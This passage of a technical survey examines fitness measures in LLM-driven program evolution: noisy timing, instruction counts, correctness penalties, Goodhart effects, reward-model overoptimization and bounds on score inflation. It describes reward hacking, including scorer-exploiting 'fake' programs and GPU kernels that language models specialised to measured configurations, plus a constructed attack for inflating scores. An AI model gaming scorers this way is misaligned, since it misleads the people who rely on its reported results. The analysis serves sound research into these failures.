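The comparison has two other weaknesses. Results varied so much between runs that the gap of 0.17 is only about twice its standard error. The evolutionary prompts also included the parent's score and a summary of how its controller had behaved, which the sampling prompts lacked, so some of the improvement may come from this feedback rather than from selection.

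### Which program should be the parent?

Always editing the highest-scoring program assumes that it will also have the best descendants. The mobile network study gives a reason to doubt this. One starting program scored 0.204 and evolved to 0.564 on average, while another started at 0.297 and reached only 0.394. The first was 40 lines long and the second 134, so the shorter program may have been easier to improve, but they also differed in other ways.

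Gupta and colleagues tested several less greedy ways of selecting programs to edit. Choosing parents from a larger group of top programs gave no significant gain on any combination of model and problem. The most promising set-up edited the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier program the rest of the time. Its advantage was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of set-ups tried, so it could easily be chance.

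The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code, and it favours high-scoring parents. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), Wang, Piękos and colleagues proposed a system that evolves the same kind of agent but judges a parent by its descendants. They argue that an agent that is good at programming tasks can still produce poor successors, and that a mediocre one can start a line that keeps improving.

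What they would like to know is how good the best agent descended from each candidate will eventually be. Since nobody can know this during the search, they estimate it from the agent's clade, which is the agent together with all its descendants so far:

clade score = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 3 and 2. Agent B passes 4, but its children pass 7 and 6. A search that ranks agents by their own scores would choose A, by 60% to 40%. The clade scores, which pool each agent's results with its children's, are 11/30 (37%) for A and 17/30 (57%) for B, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B.

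The system uses Thompson sampling to pick an agent. It draws a random plausible pass rate for each clade, with a wider spread where there have been fewer tests, and picks the agent whose clade has the highest draw. This gives little-tested agents a chance, whereas always taking the highest clade score could reward luck on a few tests. The system makes the draws less random as the budget runs out. It decides separately whether to create a new agent or test an existing one on one more task, so a weak new agent doesn't use up a full set of tests.

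Wang and colleagues compared these estimates with how much each line of agents later improved. On two programming benchmarks, the clade score correlated with later improvement at 0.78 and 0.63, while the measures used by the Darwin Gödel Machine and another self-improving agent correlated at between 0.27 and 0.44. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best agent solved 56.67% of the tasks, against 53.33% and 50% for the two earlier systems, and the search took less than half the computing time.

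The correlations are stronger evidence than the final scores. All three percentages are exact multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that the systems were tested on a small subset of the benchmark. On 60 tasks, for example, the lead over the runner-up would be two tasks. One of the earlier systems also stopped improving after 45% of its budget because of repeated errors.

The clade score adds no information about a new agent, because it is just the agent's own score until the search has created and tested some of its children. The case for looking at descendants is also strongest for agents that rewrite themselves, because a parent's skill directly affects the children it writes. In AlphaEvolve, the same models write the edits whichever program is the parent, so a parent can help only through the code it passes on. Gupta and colleagues tried a related tree search in that setting, which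 values each program partly by its descendants' scores. It helped with some models, especially on the Heilbronn problem, but not consistently across the three problems.

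## Is running time a good measure of a program's fitness?

All the ways of choosing parents compared so far rely on scores, and when people want faster software, the score is usually running time. Running times are easy to compare, and any program that finishes can be timed without anyone reading its code. Timing can also be quick. In *KREX* (2026), a typical command that a coding agent runs to test a new GPU kernel took 2.6 seconds, mostly for start-up and compilation, and the timing itself took 0.22 seconds.

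A measured running time is only how long a program took in one run, on one machine, with one set of inputs. The program's users usually care how long it will take in other runs, and often on other machines and with other inputs.

### The same program takes different times

The blog post *What Metric to Use When Benchmarking?* reports 30 timings of one small program on a laptop, ranging from 6.7 to 8.9 seconds. The laptop was on battery power with a web browser open, and plugging it in and pausing the browser made the average about five times more precise. Without those changes, timing each program once could easily have ranked a program above one that was really 5% faster.

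GPUs have a similar problem because their clock speed changes with temperature and power use. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026) reports that measurements taken minutes or hours apart typically vary by 5% to 15%. In one session described in *What Irregularity Costs* (2026), the clock rose from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz, a bigger change than several of the effects under study. If a scorer timed candidate A first and candidate B after the clock had sped up, B would look much faster even if the two were identical.

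In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) re-timed the solutions to 1,538 tasks from four benchmarks of efficient Python code. Each task comes with a standard solution and a supposedly faster one, and two of the benchmarks time each program only once. Over 30 runs of each solution, the supposedly faster one was significantly faster in only 94 tasks, or 6%.

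They then read the code for 308 of the other tasks. In 99 of them, the faster solution had no changes that would meaningfully affect performance. One only reordered its `if` conditions. The other 209 had changes that should plausibly help, but the test inputs didn't exercise them enough to show it. A search with a scorer like this would miss many real improvements, and it could keep candidates that scored well by chance, as *Feedback Over Form* (2026) found when it scored each candidate only once.

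### Warm-ups, medians and ceilings

The standard remedy is to run the program several times without timing it, then time it repeatedly and take the median. These warm-up runs let the clock speed settle, and the median limits the effect of unusually slow runs. *KernelBand* (2025) warms up for 100 milliseconds and times for 1,000. *Xe-Forge* (2026) uses 200 warm-up runs on a GPU and clears the cache, a small store of fast memory, between them. *KernelFoundry* (2026) sets a minimum total time instead of a fixed number of runs, so faster kernels get more repetitions.

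Repeating a measurement does not remove every timing error. The computer that launches a GPU kernel takes about 130 microseconds to wake up when the kernel finishes. In *What Irregularity Costs*, this delay made one program's slowest runs look four times slower than they were. To correct this, the scorer launched the kernel several times within each timed period and divided the total time by the number of launches. It also alternated between the programs, so that a change in clock speed affected all of them.

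Another option is to lock the clock at a fixed speed, but this can change the result. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) reports that a common profiling tool locks one GPU at about half its top speed, which makes the same kernels 1.82 to 1.84 times slower. Memory doesn't speed up with the processor, so at full speed a kernel spends more of its time waiting for data. This affects some kernels much more than others, so the faster of two candidates under the lock could be the slower one at full speed.

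Timing programs in a simulator removes the noise. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (2023) used gem5, which simulates a processor in detail and always gives the same time for a deterministic program. The paper warns that with enough noisy timings, even comparing a program with itself can show a "significant" speed-up. Simulation takes much more computing than a quick timing, as *ECO* (2025) notes, and its results don't exactly match real hardware. In *A Problem-Oriented Perspective and Anchor Verification for Code Optimization* (2024), speed-ups in gem5 correlated with those on real hardware at 0.89, but the real ones were 11.6% lower on average. Simulation is therefore good enough for recognising a large improvement, but less suited to choosing between two similar programs.

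Measuring each candidate repeatedly makes its score more precise but also leaves less time for trying other candidates. Bouras, Hanna and Petke (2025), in *Optimised fitness functions for automated improvement of software's execution time*, measured candidates up to five times and found that three was the best compromise. In a bibliography note on their paper, Langdon adds that this held for local search, while genetic programming did best with a single measurement. Perhaps a few wrong scores do less harm to a population than to a search that has only one current program. *Optimizing LLVM Pass Sequences with Shackleton* (2022) timed each candidate 40 times and found that timing it again whenever it reappeared in the population slowed the search without improving the results.

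For kernels like those in *KREX*, tripling the time spent measuring speed would add only about 17% to the compute used per candidate, but for SATLUTION, whose full test took an hour on 800 computing nodes, it would triple the compute used by the most demanding part of the search.

A speed-up over the original program doesn't show how much room for improvement is left. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) therefore scores kernels for Apple chips as a fraction of a roofline ceiling, the highest speed that the chip's memory and arithmetic units allow. An M1 Pro can move 200 gigabytes of data per second. A kernel that simulates heat spreading across a grid moves 8 bytes per cell, so its ceiling is 25 billion cells per second, and a kernel that updates 20 billion cells per second scores 80%. The starting program for this task already scored above 78%. Two of three language models failed to improve it,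 and the third gained 3%.

The ceiling doesn't remove noise, because the score still depends on a measured running time. Gallego saw scores shift by tens of percentage points between sessions, depending on the chip's temperature and what was in its cache. He therefore compared kernels only within one session. The ceilings also assume that data comes from main memory, but a small grid can fit in the faster cache.

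### Counting instructions instead

Researchers in genetic improvement often counted the steps a program executed instead of timing it. Langdon and Harman counted program steps in Bowtie2, and *Performance Localisation* (2016) counted executed statements or the lower-level instructions that Java programs compile to. White, Arcuri and Clark (2011), in *Evolutionary Improvement of Programs*, counted processor instructions when they evolved faster versions of eight small C functions. They preferred this to counting clock cycles because the cycle count depends heavily on the state of the machine. They also had simple embedded processors in mind, which mostly execute one instruction per cycle.

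Instruction counts vary very little between runs. Over 30 runs, the program in the blog post averaged about 12.2 billion instructions, with a margin of error of 8,701. The relative error is thousands of times smaller than when timing the same program on the same server.

But fewer instructions don't always mean less time. The same post describes a program that searches text files. Splitting it into two threads, so that it could search one file while loading the next, cut the running time by about 7% but raised the instruction count by about 5%. An evolutionary search that minimised instructions would have rejected this improvement. An existing search tool ran about 8.5 times faster with 36 threads than with 1, while executing 2% more instructions.

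Researchers still measure fitness by counting the instructions a program executes. Langdon (2025), in *Improving a Parallel C++ Intel AVX-512 SIMD Linear Genetic Programming Interpreter*, reports a 2% improvement by this measure, on code that performs up to 64 additions with one instruction. Some instructions in such code may do far more work than others, so the saving in time could be larger or smaller than 2%.

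Counting instructions in a simulator took too long for White and colleagues' largest experiments, so they estimated the count with a formula that gave each type of operation in the source code a weight. The first version gave some operations a negative weight, so a candidate could improve its score by performing more of them, and the programs quickly filled up with useless code. The researchers then ruled out negative weights. Even so, when comparing two candidates, the corrected formula picked the same one as the simulator 81% of the time for one function but only 55% for another, little better than chance.

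Clock cycles may be the best compromise. Bouras and colleagues compared 21 substitutes for running time and found that clock cycles worked best overall, 5.1% better than ordinary timing. Ordinary timing did well in short searches because it has little overhead.

### Which inputs, and which average?

Measured running time depends on the inputs, however precise the measurement. Suppose a candidate replaces a method that takes *n*³ steps with one that takes *n*². On an input of size 4, that is 64 steps against 16, and both programs finish within microseconds. On an input of size 1,000, the new method takes a thousandth of the steps. Le and colleagues retried 1,345 tasks with more demanding tests written by language models, and in about a quarter of them found a significant speed-up that the original tests had missed.

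The inputs also determine which edits are worth making. One of White and colleagues' functions computed remainders and began by checking whether the first number was zero. The evolved versions dropped this check without changing the answer. The test inputs ranged from −127 to 128, so the check saved work in only one of every 256 calls and added a little work to the others. If the inputs had ranged from −1 to 2, the check would have saved work in a quarter of the calls and been worth keeping.

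Speed also depends on the surrounding system, so Yoo (2012), in *NIA3CIN*, warned that software optimised offline may do less well in actual use. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) includes a checklist for agents that write kernels. One check is whether a gain holds on the kinds of inputs found in production, since a kernel can be tuned to the sizes in its benchmark. Another is whether any of the time is spent outside the kernel, for example in preparing its data, since a candidate that only moves work out of the timed section does not save users any time.

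Most scorers use several inputs and combine the results, which can hide a loss on some of them. *KernelBand* divides the total time of the original by the total time of the candidate. Suppose a candidate cuts a large case from 90 to 45 milliseconds but slows a small case from 1 to 3:

speed-up = (90 + 1) / (45 + 3) ≈ 1.9

The candidate looks almost twice as fast, but anyone who only needs the small case will wait three times as long. That may be acceptable to someone paying for the total computing time. Gallego uses a geometric mean, which gives each size equal weight. Here it would be √(2 × ⅓) ≈ 0.82, which is correctly a loss for someone who cares equally about both cases. But a candidate that was 4 times as fast on one size and half as fast on the other would still score 1.41, so the only sure way to see a loss is to look at the cases separately.

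### What a clock leaves out

A fast program can still be insecure. *SysLLMatic* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to speed up software. It defines performance by measures such as response time and memory use, and explicitly excludes security. In Langdon's early experiments, some candidates wrote to memory just outside an array. C++ doesn't prevent such writes, and they may cause no visible problem in a test. Removing a safety check can make a program faster, so selection for speed may favour unsafe code.

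Running time also doesn't measure whether anyone can understand the program. White and colleagues evolved many versions of their largest function that were so long they took a lot of time to analyse. Being able to understand the program matters more than usual for evolved code, because the researchers couldn't guarantee that a program was correct and recommended checking it by hand.

Behaviour that no test covers has no effect on the score. The test cases for one function, which classified triangles, contained a pattern that evolution easily exploited. White and colleagues noticed this only after all their experiments had finished. Some versions of the function used about half as many instructions as the original, but that is little evidence of real improvement.

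### Combining speed with correctness

A hard gate, which rejects any candidate that fails a test, is the simplest way to stop a search from favouring fast but wrong programs. The shop's scorer used one. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* also rejects a program after a single failed test, and Gallego gives a kernel a score of zero if it is wrong on even one size.

For numerical code, even a strict correctness check has to allow for rounding. *KernelBand* accepts an error of up to 0.0001 plus 0.0001 times the correct value, so an answer that is off by 0.001 passes when the correct value is 10. A candidate can gain speed by doing less accurate arithmetic within that margin.

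A gate that rejects any program that fails a test will discard a good candidate with one small mistake along with the hopeless ones. A search that starts from a correct program can usually tolerate this. But *A Search for Improved Performance in Regular Expressions* (2017) describes an existing program as a local optimum that evolution must escape. Escaping it may require going through versions that fail some tests. When the starting program is broken, as in bug repair, a gate can't guide the search because it doesn't show which failing programs are closer to correct.

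A penalty keeps such candidates in play but lowers their score. For example:

score = speed-up − *w* × (share of tests failed)

Suppose one candidate runs twice as fast as the original but drops a feature and fails 1 of 50 tests. Another is correct and runs 1.3 times as fast as the original.

| Weight *w* | Drops a feature (2×, fails 1 of 50) | Correct (1.3×) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 35 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
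| 50 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The correct program wins only if *w* is greater than 35. With a weight of 10, a program that failed every test would lose 10 points, but one that failed a single test in 50 would lose only 0.2. Adding tests makes the problem worse, because *w* would have to exceed 70 if the program failed only one test in 100. No fixed weight is safe unless the speed-up has an upper limit. If the faulty candidate ran 5 times as fast, for example, even a weight of 100 would be too low with the original 50 tests.

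White and colleagues avoided this by rescaling the total error and the instruction count to lie between 0 and 1, using *x*/(*x* + 1), and multiplying the error part by 128. Lower scores were better. A program with no errors scored below 1, while an error of 1 added 64 points, so no saving in instructions could make up for a wrong answer. Slightly wrong programs still scored better than very wrong ones. Programs that crashed or didn't compile got the worst possible score, which the researchers called a "death penalty".

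A Pareto front avoids weights by keeping every candidate that no other candidate beats. One candidate beats another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The candidate that drops a feature and the correct one would both be on the front, because the first is faster and the second passes more tests. A third candidate that ran 1.2 times as fast and failed one test would be left out, because both of the others beat it.

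Somebody still has to choose a program from the Pareto front. If a team will only use programs that pass every test, the faulty ones are useful only as parents. White and colleagues hoped that faulty programs would contain efficient pieces that evolution could recombine, but they found little sign of this. For each of the eight functions, they looked at the ten settings that most often produced error-free programs. Six of the ten settings for the largest function used a Pareto method, compared with only 2 of the 70 for the other seven functions.

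### Google's advice on scoring

Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users to give programs partial credit, even for constraints that the final program must satisfy. A program that passes 4 of 5 tests should score 0.8 instead of being thrown out, because it is probably closer to a solution than one that passes none. In the same guidance, Google Cloud recommends a penalty score of −10,000 or −100,000 for reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task.

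The aim is presumably to help programs that are nearly correct and penalize those that cheat, but test results alone aren't enough to tell them apart. An unfinished program and one that drops a feature can both pass 49 of 50 tests, and under the advice on partial credit both get 0.98.

Adding speed to the score can then give the faulty program a higher score than the correct one. Google Cloud suggests dividing each measurement by its starting value and combining the results in a weighted sum, such as *w*₁*A* − *w*₂*L* − *w*₃*M*. The letters probably stand for accuracy, latency (running time) and memory. If the weights are equal and memory use doesn't change, the first two terms give 0.98 − 0.50 = 0.48 for the program that drops a feature and 1 − 0.77 = 0.23 for the correct one. The correct program would score higher only if accuracy had more than 13 times the weight of running time.

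The guidance also contains a rule that can solve this problem, although Google presents it for a different purpose. If the goal is to win matches in a game, a score that counts only wins produces many ties. Google suggests breaking them with the share of available points that a program scored:

score = matches won + *w* × (points scored / points possible), with *w* < 1

The second term is always less than 1, so it can never outweigh an extra win, but it could if its weight were larger. If *w* were 5, a program with two wins and 90% of the points would score 6.5, while one with three wins and 10% of the points would score 3.5. Google warns that the search would then select for points at the expense of wins.

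The same rule works for tests and speed. The score can be the number of tests passed plus 0.9 times the share of running time saved, with a slower program counted as saving nothing. The program that drops a feature then gets 49 + 0.45 = 49.45, and the correct one gets 50 + 0.21 = 50.21. Programs that fail some tests still get partial credit and can become parents, but no amount of speed lets them outscore a program that passes more tests.

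None of these methods helps if no test uses the missing feature, as when GenProg switched off POST. The faster program would then win under the gate, the penalty and the tie-breaking rule, and would be the only one on the Pareto front.

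## Why does selection raise the score faster than the quality?

A missing test can let a faulty program win, but selection would overstate the winner's quality even if the tests covered everything. Every measured score contains some error, and a candidate is more likely to rank first when the error is in its favour. Goodhart's law covers this effect and several others that work differently. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four such effects.

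### Four ways for a measure to fail

In regressional Goodhart, the score equals the goal plus some noise. Picking the highest score also favours lucky noise, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests. For example, a program may come top because the machine was less busy during its timing run. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches unusual candidates for which the measure no longer works. Sometimes the measure was a simplification that suited only ordinary cases, as with White and colleagues' first formula for estimating instruction counts, which rewarded useless operations. In other cases the measuring instrument has a limit. A timer that counts whole milliseconds can rank sorting functions that take 40 and 3,100 milliseconds, but it gives the same reading for every program that finishes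 in under one millisecond. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a measure that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Suppose a company notices that its well-commented programs have fewer bugs, because careful programmers write more comments and make fewer mistakes. If the company tells a language model to add comments, the number of bugs stays the same.

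Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent with its own goals. One version is the "cobra effect", named after a story that may be untrue, in which British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a programmer paid for each bug fixed might introduce bugs in order to fix them.

Manheim and Garrabrant list evolution among the forms of selection pressure, which is enough to produce regressional and extremal Goodhart effects even when nobody is trying to cheat. For example, GenProg's random edits damaged PHP and crashed the script that scored them. This was extremal Goodhart because the exit code was a usable sign of success for working programs, but not for the damaged ones the search reached.

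A language model is harder to classify. A model that writes code to raise a score resembles the snake breeders, whether or not it has goals in any deeper sense. The blog post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial kind is defined by agents and the others by statistics, although its author was unsure about this objection and later largely dropped it. The objection has some force for code. A sorting function that checks for the shop's five test lists and prints stored answers would count as extremal if random edits produced it, and perhaps as adversarial if a model wrote it to raise the score. Yet the two programs could be identical, and the same extra test would expose either one.

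### The winner is partly lucky

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Write each candidate's score as

score = quality + error

and suppose that quality and error are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. Quality and error contribute to the sum in exactly the same way, so on average each makes up half of it.

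| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The winner of 1,000 candidates is better than the winner of 10, and choosing the highest score is still the best policy. But the score rises twice as fast as the quality, so its overestimate of the quality grows from 1.1 to 2.3.

If quality and error vary by different amounts, the share of the winner's score that is real is

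Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose a search times 200 equally fast programs once each, with a noise of 2%. The variance of quality is zero, so none of the winner's lead is real, yet the winner will look about 5.5% faster than average. If the programs' true speeds vary by 1%, the real share is 1/(1 + 4), or a fifth. The winner then looks 6.1% faster and is really 1.2% faster. Late in a run, when most new candidates differ only slightly from their parents, the real share is probably smaller still.

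This also helps decide whether to time more candidates or time each one more often. Averaging four timings halves the noise to 1%. With the same total of 200 timings, the search could test 50 candidates four times each, and its winner would be 1.6% faster on average instead of 1.2%. If the real differences between candidates were larger, it would be better to try more candidates.

One lucky timing can hold back a (1+1) loop for a long time. Suppose the current best program is no faster than the original but looked 5.5% faster in its only timing. A new candidate that really is 3% faster will replace it only if the candidate's own timing overstates its speedup by more than 2.5 points, which happens about 11% of the time. Retiming the current best program every round would remove this obstacle.

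### When the quality starts to fall

With normally distributed error, more search never makes the expected winner worse, but experiments on language models have shown that with real measures it can. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the "gold" standard instead. They trained smaller models to imitate it, generated many answers to each question, and picked the one that a small model scored highest.

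As the number of answers grew, the gold score of the chosen answer first rose and then fell. For the best of *n* answers, the results fitted

gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved from the model's typical answers. It grows slowly, from about 1.2 at *n* = 10 to 3.2 at *n* = 60,000. The constant *α* reflects the early gain from selection, and *β* reflects the damage. The gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data generally led to better gold scores.

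They also proved the variance rule above. If normal error were the only problem, the gold score would have kept rising, so they concluded that some of the error must have been of another kind.

Later work looked at how much the training data limits the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

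√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the amount of selection, equal to *d*² in the formula above. They proved this for a simplified model and then tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large gold model, where the formula fitted well. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further selection has no more real improvement to find. Better data raises this ceiling very slowly, since squaring the number of comparisons raises it by only 41%.

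The formula may not carry over to code, because a program's test results are not preference comparisons. But the underlying reason does carry over, which is that a scorer contains limited information about what people want, and trying more candidates doesn't add any.

### One fake in a thousand

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether too much selection is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning the probability of errors far from the average. Too much selection is dangerous when that tail is long. Timing noise usually causes modest errors, while a fault in a scorer can add an enormous error to a few candidates and none to the rest.

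Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 is a fake. A fake scores 10, far above any genuine candidate, but its true quality is 0, the average. The other candidates follow the normal model from before. A search of *n* candidates includes at least one fake with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Candidates | Chance of a fake | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
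| 100 | 10% | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| 8,000 | 99.97% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The expected quality peaks at around 140 candidates and then falls, while the score keeps rising. The longest search therefore looks the most successful by score, although its winner is no better than a candidate picked at random. If the fakes lost data instead of being average in quality, the longest search would do worse than no search.

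Repeated measurement doesn't help against fakes, because a program that gets an undeserved high score once will usually get it again. Small trials don't help much either, because at this rate of fakes, a trial of 100 candidates has a 90% chance of containing none. A team could easily see no fakes in a trial and then start a run of 8,000 candidates.

The calculation assumes that every candidate has the same independent chance of being a fake. This stops being true once evolution finds a fake, because the fake becomes a parent and its children can inherit the trick. The rate may also rise if the prompt shows the model which programs scored well. If the scorer has no fault that the model's edits can exploit, the search might never produce a fake. The figure of 1 in 1,000 therefore illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for any real system.

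### A pool of programs with one bad winner

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, looked for the same decline among real programs. The programs had to find the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. Their search score came from 15 synthetic data sets, and Smith later tested them on 53 held-out sets that used real genomic DNA. The held-out score measures how well a program's patterns separate binding sites from background DNA, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

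A language model wrote 114 programs independently from the same prompt. Smith then simulated searches of different sizes by drawing programs at random from this set and picking the one with the highest search score. The chosen program's held-out score, averaged over 5,000 searches of each size, fell as the searches got larger. Among most of the programs, a higher search score went with a higher held-out score, but the program with the highest search score did badly on the held-out sets, and larger searches were more likely to include it.

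Smith repeated the simulation with programs written from a different prompt. None of these programs was a fake of this kind, and as the search grew, the held-out score of the chosen program rose and then levelled off. The two pools show that selection alone can make the result worse, but only if there is a bad program to select.

The two pools can't show how common such programs are. The decline in the first pool depends on one program out of 114. If the second prompt had produced such programs at the same rate, there would still have been a 48% chance of finding none among the 83 tested, so the difference between the pools could be due to chance.

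Smith's main experiment compared independent sampling with ten versions of a looping agent that revised its program in response to its scores. The most successful version, which had the shortest prompt, reached an average best search score of 0.89 over ten runs, and one run reached 0.999. The best of 15 independent programs would be expected to score about 0.85. The loop's advantage disappeared on the held-out sets, where the best program from these runs scored 0.874 and the best independent program scored 0.876.

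In another run the decline was visible over time. An early program scored 0.816 on the held-out sets, one from the middle of the run scored 0.844, and a late one scored 0.699, although the run's search score had climbed to 1.019. (A search score above 1 suggests that it included more than accuracy, probably a bonus for speed.)

Smith also ran OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve on the task. Programs from the middle of their runs scored about 0.85 to 0.86 on the held-out sets. The final champions had search scores of around 1, but they either scored 0.58 to 0.60 on the held-out sets or found no patterns in real DNA. These results are stronger evidence than the simulated searches because they don't depend on a single program, though they still come from one task with only 15 data sets in the scorer.

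The best held-out score in the study, 0.882, came from a CodeEvolve run whose search score never exceeded 0.836. Two repeats of that run produced held-out scores of only 0.805 and 0.702, so the first result doesn't show that a mediocre search score is a good sign. Picking the best of hundreds of programs by their held-out score is also selection, so the 0.882 is probably partly due to luck.

### How much can repeated feedback inflate a score?

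Even a scorer with no noise and no bugs can give inflated scores if the search uses it repeatedly. Each result reveals a little about the test cases, and the search can use that information to produce later candidates that fit those cases in particular. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) gives a formula for an upper bound on this inflation.

In Gallego's model, a scorer holds a fixed set of test configurations, such as input sizes, and a program's measured score is its average over that set. Its true score is its average over all the configurations that could have been in the set. With probability at least 1 − *β*, no candidate's measured score exceeds its true score by more than

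*r* = *B* √( ((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/*β*)) / (2*N*) )

The terms are:

- *B*, the range of possible scores, which is 1 if scores run from 0 to 1;
- *N*, the number of test configurations;
- *k*, the total feedback in bits, where one yes-or-no answer is one bit;
- *β*, the accepted risk that the limit fails, such as 0.05.

The proof starts with a program chosen before anyone draws the test configurations. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the program's measured score exceeds its true score by *r* or more with probability at most e^(−2*Nr*²/*B*²). A search chooses its programs after seeing feedback, but *k* bits of feedback can take only 2^*k* values. Once the search's random choices are fixed, it can propose at most 2^(*k*+1) different programs, counting the starting one. Allowing each program a failure probability of *β*/2^(*k*+1) keeps the total risk below *β*,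 and solving for *r* gives the formula.

Take a (1+1) loop with 10 rounds and 3 test configurations. If the model learns only whether each candidate beat the current best, *k* is 10. With *β* = 0.05,

*r* = *B* √( (11 × 0.693 + 3.00) / 6 ) ≈ 1.33*B*

The limit is larger than the entire range of scores. For a program that scores 0.9 out of 1, it guarantees only that the true score is above −0.43, which the range of scores already implies. The limit is so large largely because there are only three configurations. Even for a single program chosen in advance, it would be 0.71*B*.

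Most systems give the model far more than one bit per round. If it receives three full-precision numbers per round, *k* rises to 1,920 and the limit rises to 14.9*B*. To guarantee that a measured score is accurate to within a tenth of the range, the loop would need about 530 configurations with yes-or-no feedback and about 67,000 with full-precision numbers.

These figures are for the worst case, so a real ten-round search may inflate its score by much less. The limit has to hold for every way of choosing programs, including one designed to exploit the feedback. When the limit exceeds the score range, it is not evidence for or against the result.

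The formula also depends on assumptions that many scorers don't meet. The configurations must be independent random draws from the ones that matter to users, but people often choose a few convenient sizes by hand. The feedback must have a finite number of possible values, and the scores must have fixed limits, which an uncapped speed-up lacks. Most importantly, even the "true score" can be a poor measure of quality. If a program exploits a flaw in the scorer on every possible configuration, its measured and true scores agree, so the formula doesn't reveal the problem. It also doesn't reveal when a fitness function leaves out something people want.

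Gallego also proves that the limit can't be improved by much, by constructing a search that inflates its score at nearly the maximum rate. Suppose programs can recognise which of several equally common groups a configuration belongs to, and can perform better on some groups at the expense of others. The attack works like this:

1. Pair up the groups, for example small inputs with large ones.
2. For each pair, submit a program that does better by *σ* on the first group and worse by *σ* on the second, and compare it with a neutral program.
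3. If it wins, the test set contains more configurations from the first group. If it loses, the second group is more common.
4. Combine the answers into one program that does better on the more common group of every pair and worse on the other.

The final program is no better than the neutral one over all possible configurations, because its gains and losses cancel. It scores higher on the test set because that set happens to contain more of the groups it favours. With *m* groups, where *m* is at most a quarter of *N*, this inflates the score by at least (*σ*/8)√(*m*/*N*) on average.

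For 48 configurations in 12 groups, the attack needs six yes-or-no answers. If *σ* is half the score range, the theorem guarantees an average inflation of about 3 points out of 100, and Gallego's simulation produced 14. Each answer revealed little information, and none of the programs broke the scorer.

The attack works only if a program can recognise the test configurations. If the test sizes come from a very large range in which no single value is likely, a program that treats a few specific sizes differently will rarely match the ones tested, and Gallego proves that it can then inflate its score only slightly. This doesn't protect against a program that treats whole ranges differently, such as everything below 1,000, because it doesn't need to guess an exact size.

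Gallego had software check the proofs, except for two standard inequalities that he assumed. This makes a mathematical mistake unlikely, but it can't show that language models behave like the attack. His claim that the theory shows gaming to be "inevitable" goes too far, because the theorem shows only that a search *could* inflate its score this way. His kernel experiments are better evidence that some searches do, since the models wrote special code for the measured configurations without being told to cheat.

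## How do evolved programs succeed on the measured cases and fail on others?

Gallego had three language models write faster GPU kernels for 22 tasks, using a scorer that worked as intended. Of the 53 runs that beat the original kernel on the measured cases, 37 also beat it on a case that the search hadn't used, and 16 did not. Most of those 16 runs overfit, producing kernels that did well on the few measured cases and badly on others.

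### Three measured configurations and one hidden one

Ten of the tasks are scientific computations from Metal-Sci, such as simulating waves or molecules. The other twelve are cryptographic tasks, such as computing hashes. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each ran a (1+1) loop on the tasks, usually for 10 to 15 rounds.

In every round, the scorer ran the new kernel on three configurations, which usually differed only in size. The model received the speed and correctness for each. All the tasks used Metal-Sci's score, a geometric mean of speeds relative to the chip's ceiling. After the last round, Gallego ran the final kernel on a fourth configuration that had played no part in the search. Depending on the task, this configuration had just a new size, a different hash function, or data with a different distribution.

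The specifications required kernels to work for any parameter values. But a kernel reads those values when it runs, so it can treat some configurations differently from others. The models' prompt also described how the scorer would compute the score.

Gallego counted a run as a win if the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the original on the measured configurations. The win transferred if the kernel was also correct and at least 5% faster on the hidden configuration. Of the 16 kernels that failed this test, two gave wrong answers, ten were slower than the original, and four ran at about the same speed.

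He then looked for the cause of each failure. The table gives speeds relative to the original kernel. Its last row covers wins that passed the hidden test only because the task specification had revealed the hidden configuration.

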